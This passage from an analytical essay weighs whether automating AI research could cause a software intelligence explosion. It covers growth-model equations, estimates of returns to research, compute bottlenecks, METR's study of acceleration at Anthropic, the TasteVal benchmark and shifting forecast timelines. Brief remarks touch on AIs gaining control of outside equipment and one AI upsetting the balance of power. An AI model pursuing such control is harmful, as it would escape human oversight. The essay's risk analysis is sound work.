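*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time.

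Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half, the third a little over one, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. Because the workforce doubles each time, the doublings keep getting faster as long as each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

The general version is an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation. Let A be the level of the software, measured so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Let R be research effort. With suitable units, the proportional growth rate of A is

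*g* = R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the problems get harder. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given effort to about 71% of its previous level.

If humans do the research and nobody hires more of them, R stays the same and growth slows. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to A. Putting R = A into the equation gives

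*g* = A^(λ − β),

so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows the results for β = 0.5 if the first doubling takes a month.

| λ | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
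|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 14 | 42 |

In the top row, all the doublings, however many there are, finish within about 15 months. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last. But the first thousandfold gain takes 7.5 months in the top row and 14 in the bottom, a much smaller difference than one might expect from the words "explosion" and "fizzle". When *r* is near 1, the length of the first doubling matters more to anyone planning for the first year than whether *r* is above or below 1.

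Eth and Davidson think the first doubling might take a month or two, compared with about six months when they wrote, because a company that can train such an AI can also run a huge number of copies. Their examples leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1 and makes the effect of *r* stronger. At *r* = 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software would improve about 30-fold in under a year even though progress is slowing. At *r* = 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth less than five.

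### Estimating *r*

*r* is roughly the number of times that software doubles when total research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve SAT problems. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson tell readers to be especially skeptical of that last estimate.

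Their best guess starts at 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the direct estimates because those leave out both new capabilities and the techniques that make a trained model more useful without retraining it. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because AI researchers had more computing power every year during the period the estimates cover. Some of the progress that seems to come from extra researchers may have come from extra chips, and a software-only explosion would have no extra chips.

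The upward and downward adjustments are about as large as the differences detectable in the data, so the final range depends heavily on judgment. The range is also centred on 1 on a ratio scale. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" on fixed hardware, but nobody can be confident either way.

Eth and Davidson also consider the time it takes to train a new model, which the equation leaves out. The largest training runs last months, so progress can't become very fast if each AI can design only a slightly better successor and every successor needs a run that long. They answer that companies could use some of each improvement to shorten the next run. For example, after a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still put ten times as much effective computing into the new model. They expect retraining to delay an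 explosion but not prevent it.

That is plausible for a takeoff that lasts a year or two. It is less helpful for one expected to last a few weeks, because even a single two-month training run would be too long. Nearly all the early gains would then have to come from changes that need little training, such as better tools, better instructions or short periods of extra training on particular tasks.

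Eventually *r* must fall, because there is some limit to what anyone can do with a given set of computers. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to be just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans may only have been the first animals clever enough to do science, and the AI's training would probably use far more computation than a human brain does by adulthood. They are probably right that AI could improve well beyond human level, but nobody knows how *r* would change as AI improved.

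### When computing power runs short

Doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't automatically double the number of experiments. If the chemistry company hired a thousand brilliant chemists but kept its six robot arms, the chemists would choose better experiments for a while, then spend most of their time waiting for a turn. AI researchers could end up waiting for computing power in the same way, because they need it for their experiments.

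Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let L be research labour, K computing power and Y effective research effort, and start from L = K = 1. A common choice is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Unlimited labour can therefore multiply output by at most 2 when ρ = −1, and by at most 16 when ρ = −0.25.

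| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Any such ceiling eventually stops an explosion, because the problems keep getting harder after effective effort has stopped growing. Suppose ρ = −0.25 and unlimited AI labour arrives all at once, raising effective effort 16-fold. With λ = 0.6, software progress becomes about 5.3 times as fast. With β = 0.5, growth returns to its original rate once the software is about 28 times better. At ρ = −1, growth returns to that rate once the software is only 2.3 times better.

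Epoch AI used this argument against a software explosion. Citing a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, it concluded that the process would end before software became even ten times as efficient. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, but he doubted that they apply to AI research.

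One of Davidson's reasons is that the economists usually studied cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automated AI research could change it by many factors of ten. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in how smart or fast workers are. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one.

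Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. At ρ = −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make AI software improve six times as fast as it does now. He thinks they could do better by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping hopeless experiments early and learning more from small ones. Some of these improvements, he argues, have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. This seems reasonable, though it relies on his and other researchers' intuition about a situation nobody has seen. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion mostly unaffected.

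Davidson then gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, which he defines strictly as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. Effective compute counts a more efficient training method as if it were more chips.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In the formula, K should then be the number of experiments instead of the number of chips, and it grows along with L. Both inputs double whenever the software gets twice as good, so Y doubles too and has no ceiling.

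The skeptic answers that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, because ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones. The number of these experiments they can run depends on the ratio of research computing to training computing, which better algorithms don't change. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the stock of chips.

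Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which side is right. They collected estimates of staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in total. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. If one can easily substitute for the other, companies should have shifted their spending strongly towards computing.

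They measure this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for computing without limit, and if it is below 1, there is a limit. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted research computing directly, and at −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

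The results differ because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. The same spending records could therefore reflect companies buying more computing as it became cheaper, or paying more for experiments they couldn't do without.

If σ is 2.58, an explosion still requires *r* > 1. If σ is near zero, an explosion requires problems to get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set one off. In the borderline case of σ = 1 (ρ = 0 in the table), the condition depends on how much labour contributes. If labour and computing contribute equally, *r* has to exceed 2, so even this mild bottleneck could prevent an explosion under Eth and Davidson's more optimistic estimates.

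Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both figures. Their weakest data are on research computing, which they assume was always a third of training computing. They base that ratio on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

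### Two calculations from autumn 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* came out in September 2026, with Whitfill and Wu among its nine authors. It avoids guessing the production function and asks how much one generation of AI helps to build the next. A loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability).

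The first quantity is about 1, because algorithms improved roughly threefold a year while research inputs grew at about the same rate. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

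To estimate the actual gain per point, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero at the start. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated it at about fourfold. Since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, each point was worth about 9%. This is too little, because the gain over the 16 points would have had to be roughly tenfold.

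The fourfold estimate is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. The same paper mentions a survey of technical workers in which the gains were 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, these gains would come to only 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would be between three and seven times too weak. But the effect per point is probably rising. AI that can finish half a research project is worth much more to a company than AI that can complete a line of code, so an average over the whole period is a poor guide to the next model's effect.

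The paper also shows how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process need a thousand times less computing would cut the total by just under half, and further improvements would achieve almost nothing until AI could also improve the other process. The paper calls this a growth spurt. Someone inside the company might find it hard to tell the start of a growth spurt from the start of an explosion.

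In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to a different simplification, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

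An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, but progress is still limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to be spread over more tasks, so the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli divides the annual growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research labour, 0.86 (both in logarithms), and gets a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives capability a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

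Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect uncertain and mostly old data. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. A company would do more to settle the question by publishing that rate than by publishing another survey of its engineers.

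However, the model covers the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments or for training new models, which is a large omission. Whitfill and Wu's less favourable result would therefore lower the share of draws that end in an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises another possibility that would also lower this share, that many better algorithms help only in larger training runs. A company with a fixed number of chips might then discover such algorithms and be unable to use them.

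### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to help improve itself and thinks it is already superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. But he estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His estimate seems far more pessimistic than the comparison of 9% with 15%, but most of the gap disappears if the survey's lower productivity figures are right.

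His best evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. An AI that never repaired its mistakes would complete a project of 20 such tasks alone about 5% of the time, assuming failures were independent. Real agents do catch some of their mistakes. Anthropic's figures similarly show that AI took part in or led more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

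These records also cast doubt on Tadepalli's estimate for capability. According to Naam, OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes from January to July 2026, and July's results were similar to the average. If the length of task they could handle in real research had doubled about every four months, as it did in METR's tests, July should have been well above the average. Researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some progress. But if this length grows more slowly in real research than in tests, capability could be the obstacle after all.

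Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, considers whether large numbers of agents could make up for these weaknesses. He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but does little to help them solve harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. In the growth equation, his argument implies a small λ. If λ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, *r* would be only 0.4. However, his evidence is about copies of today's models, and better software would also produce better agents. Naam also accepts that the experimental data is limited.

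The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Every model in this section implies that each advance will take more resources than the last. In Eth and Davidson's explosive example, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, but progress still speeds up because the number of researchers doubles. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that β is greater than zero, but the dispute is over whether β is greater than λ. Garicano and Imas's point is stronger against people who expect AI companies to sustain a long acceleration by buying more chips, since investors may refuse to keep paying more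 for each step.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. He argues that automated researchers can check many of their ideas against a score and practise on thousands of similar problems, and that much progress comes from persistently combining existing ideas. He adds that AI works about ten times as fast as a human and doesn't stop at night, so each automated researcher could do around 50 times as much work in a week. Machine learning usually needs more computing power than mathematics, so his comparison is most convincing for research that needs only small experiments, which raises again the question that Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

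The loop Naam measured is also changing. Over six months of 2026, the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold, which suggests that its researchers had found them much more useful. METR later concluded that AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. A loop that is five times too weak could remain too weak for years if it strengthened slowly, or for only a few model generations if each were much better at research than the last. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

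### From better software to knowledge and control

A measures how much work the software gets from a computer, so an infinite A, which the equation for *r* > 1 gives after 15 months, would not mean an omniscient machine. If A grew a thousandfold, a supplier that had been running 10,000 AI researchers could run ten million of the same quality. Whitfill and Wu point out that explosive growth in A implies explosive growth in the number of AIs, but implies explosive growth in their intelligence only if one also assumes that intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute does.

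That assumption may hold over a large range. Companies usually use efficiency gains to build more capable models, and nothing suggests that this will stop at human level. But if the ten million researchers still had the old model's blind spots, they might all overlook the same thing.

The improvement could also stay within a few fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. A supplier's AI could become extremely good at cutting the cost of training runs while the laboratory agent became only slightly better at noticing water contamination in the solvent.

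Hanson expects something like this. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks that make everything easier to learn. If AI is similar, developers would have to work on many subjects separately, and large gains in mathematics and coding would help little with most other jobs. He accepts that one AI could upset the balance of power if it were far ahead of all others at military and security coding, but he worries much less if many companies sell similar abilities.

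None of these models contains a variable for facts that nobody has measured, or for passwords, reactors, robots and people who resist. An analyst who uses a high value of *r* to support the extreme baseline therefore needs separate arguments for how the AIs would learn what isn't in their data and how they would get control of equipment outside the data centre.

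## What measurements and past forecasts show

AI companies keep most of the figures needed for the growth models private, but Anthropic let an outside group, METR, study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it had trained its models, data on computing power and staff, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings at length.

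The main result comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration, but that leaves possible causes other than AI, such as a good idea from a human researcher. METR estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports with a warning about how uncertain it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and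 attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The finding also doesn't settle whether AI research could run away on a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

Employees told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised this part of METR's findings in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence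 in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so people outside the company could easily have missed it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

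### Hidden evidence and easy tasks

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on that evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and it did criticise Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

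Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the test scores cover tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. A laboratory agent could improve quickly at predicting yields, which a computer can score, without getting much better at noticing a mislabelled flask. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But further automation could already be making progress faster than the measured rate.

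Staff estimated much larger gains in their own productivity. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls, and because they described individuals' speed rather than the company's.

There are good reasons for this caution. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Even people who judge their speed correctly can misjudge its value, because AI leads them to do extra tasks that it makes easy but that weren't worth doing before. METR distinguished speed from value in a May 2026 survey for this reason. In the same month, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample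 size and how it framed its questions.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produced. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2021–2024 level. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula makes each researcher

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so the whole company speeds up by less. Kwa borrows an estimate in which overall speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' productivity, which gives

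2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions. AI may also use more lines of code than a person to do the same job, or write code nobody needed. In METR's trial, programmers with access to AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for that would lower the productivity figure to about 2.1.

The same formula can be used to roughly check the staff's answers. If people really were 12 times as productive, the company would be moving almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range. The formula could be wrong, but it is more likely that the staff overestimated.

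### A test of research judgment

Luuk's simulation treated intelligence as the ability to choose the right experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure a similar ability in AI research. They wrote eight new research problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each attempt, the AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Differences between the tested models' results should therefore come mostly from judgment rather than programming skill.

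Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to about 17 hours of computing where the expert needed the full 40. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

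The other measure ignores speed and compares the model's final score with the expert's. It has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two results are compatible because an expert's score hardly improves from day to day near the end of a long project, so a slightly better researcher can pass it many hours earlier. The fast trend matters more if an AI company mainly wants to save on experiments, while the slow trend matters more if it needs results that no expert has reached.

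A language model sorted 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may not show a limit specific to AI. Good combinations of known methods may have been enough for these problems.

The test made research easier in an important way by giving the AI the exact scoring rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that rule in four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and no human expert attempted the harder version. The test also didn't require anyone to decide which problem was worth solving. However, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an average human attempt $9,123, so a company could buy 32 AI attempts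 for the price of one expert's.

In Luuk's simulation, a superintelligent agent was at most nine times as fast as a regular one. If the trend of doubling every three months continued, AI would be nine times as efficient as the best expert in TasteVal in about six months. The comparison is loose because Luuk invented the regular agent and training small models is very different from chemistry. Still, it suggests that his "superintelligent" agent isn't an especially extreme assumption for research in which a computer can run the experiments.

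### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published each change in its forecasts since *AI 2027*. For much of that time it focused on the Automated Coder, which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table gives median dates for this milestone, meaning the forecaster thought earlier and later arrival equally likely. The dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

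| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Real progress compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | — |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65% as fast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% as fast |

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding in early 2027. The dates forecast in December were much later, but the next two updates moved them closer to early 2027 again.

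Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give several reasons for the change in April. Their forecasting model relied on METR's time horizon, which they had concluded was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. He lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, though nobody can yet measure the right threshold. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

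For the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second has a simple version. Let *u* be today's speed-up, and suppose that *u* − 1 doubles every D months until the speed-up reaches 20, the level Kokotajlo associated with the Automated Coder. The wait in months is then

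D × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs were *u* = 2 and D = 5, which give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The next table shows the wait for other plausible inputs. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's staff had estimated a speed-up of 4.

| Speed-up today | Wait if D = 3.5 months | Wait if D = 5 months |
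|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

The formula can give anything from nine months to nearly three years, depending largely on whether one uses the experiment's results or what the staff reported. In the full model, the methods based on time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed all produced similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging but stressed that they were still very uncertain.

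Less than three months later, METR's findings surprised them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The update put the real acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

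All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial slowdown. A company with such an AI would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

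One of their new methods uses the old model but keeps only the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those futures is February 2027. When they also required the speedup in May to be only 1.2-fold, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The filtered result deserves less trust than its precision suggests. The futures that passed the filter come from a small part of the model's input range, where several inputs have unusual values. They are a good guide to what comes next if the model missed the acceleration because those inputs really are unusual, but they may be no guide at all if it missed because it leaves out something important. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

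The agreement between methods in August turned out to offer little protection against a surprise. All three methods extended recent trends, so a change in those trends could make them all wrong at once. A single new measurement can also shift the dates considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

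A risk analyst can still use the group's work to see which assumptions matter most and how wide the range of dates should be. But the chemistry company couldn't sensibly base its safety plan on one median. If it had used Lifland's in December 2025, it would have expected human programmers to be indispensable until 2032. RAND's advice not to wait for agreement on probabilities fits this record.

### How often past technologies jumped

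Trends in AI cover only a few years, so some forecasters look to older technologies for a base rate, or how often sudden jumps happen. AI Impacts made the largest attempt, and Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020) describes the results for 37 technological trends, such as building height, the speed of transatlantic travel and the power of explosives.

For each trend, the researchers extrapolated earlier progress and measured any jump above it in years of progress at the old rate. If the best yield of a reaction had been rising by one percentage point a year and a new catalyst suddenly added 12 points, the jump would be 12 years. They found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead on at least one measure. The first atomic bomb, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per kilogram.

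Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they do happen. Treating ten events in 37 trends as a probability for AI would be a mistake, because the sample probably contains too many jumps. The researchers chose some of the trends because people had suggested them as likely places to find jumps.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also exaggerates some of them. A modest improvement counts as centuries of progress if hardly anything had improved before. Explosives had gained power per kilogram very slowly before the atomic bomb, so the bomb's jump equals an enormous number of years. The bomb would have been a huge advance by any other measure, but the list also includes the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the longest span in the world in 1931 and changed little outside New York and New Jersey.

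A more basic objection is that technologies such as bridges don't design their own successors, and AI might. If it does, jumps could be more common in AI than in other technologies. But they could be less common if many companies are competing to take every easy improvement, as Christiano expects. The historical record can't show which effect is larger.

AI Impacts looked for jumps of at least ten years' progress. In the METR result, Anthropic gained about one extra year of progress, spread over twelve months. That isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, although enough such years in a row would have the same effect as one.

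### What experts expected

Expert surveys could also provide a baseline. In 2016, Grace and others asked 352 machine-learning researchers what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer gave only a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI would become vastly better than humans within two years of that point.

Answers like this depend heavily on the wording. In a much larger survey by the same group in 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave even odds by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

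More specific questions may work better. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants were to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, then estimate the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast. This separates the question of when AI gets good at research from what happens next. With only 18 participants, though, one or two unusual answers could change the overall results.

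People who know the subject well can also make inaccurate forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz says he was not very surprised.

### Evidence that could separate a jump from a gradual takeoff

Most of these results fit both views. Christiano would expect the pace of research to double partway through a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium also allows for this doubling, since a pile just below the threshold already multiplies neutrons for a while. Short timelines don't favour either view. The forecasters' surprise in November shows that their model was wrong, but it doesn't show that AI had advanced suddenly.

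The evidence from Anthropic counts somewhat against one version of the sudden jump, in which AI contributes almost nothing to research until it can do all of it. According to METR, AI became a powerful assistant first. But it hasn't yet taken over the most important parts of training, and there could still be a threshold at that point.

Whether the gains come steadily or in a jump would be more informative than their size. If each of the next five models were a little better than the last at doing research on its own, and the time between them shrank from two months to one, the takeoff would be gradual but frighteningly quick. If four of the models improved as usual and the fifth could do the work of the whole research staff, that would be strong evidence against the gradual view, provided that the company had tested the first four properly. An increase in computing power or a relaxed restriction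 on what the AI could do would complicate the comparison.

AI companies could run a cleaner test by predicting each model's scores before training it. Anthropic already makes such forecasts, and METR saw some for a future model. If the predictions kept proving accurate, including on messy tasks, last year's tests would be a reasonable guide to this year's agent. A model that scored years ahead of its forecast would be the clearest sign of a jump that outsiders could expect to get. A company could publish the size of its forecast errors without revealing how it trained its models.

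## What an extreme baseline does to a risk analysis

The chemistry company has to decide this year which safeguards to pay for, whatever forecasters conclude about the speed of AI progress. Engineers and regulators in other fields have long made such decisions by imagining a worst case, but the worst cases they could use all had limits.

### Worst cases with limits

In a 1957 report, the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that if a large reactor near a city released half of its radioactive material into the air, the accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The calculation assumed that every barrier had failed, and nobody could give a reliable probability for that. It couldn't help anyone decide how strong a containment building should be, because it assumed the building had already failed.

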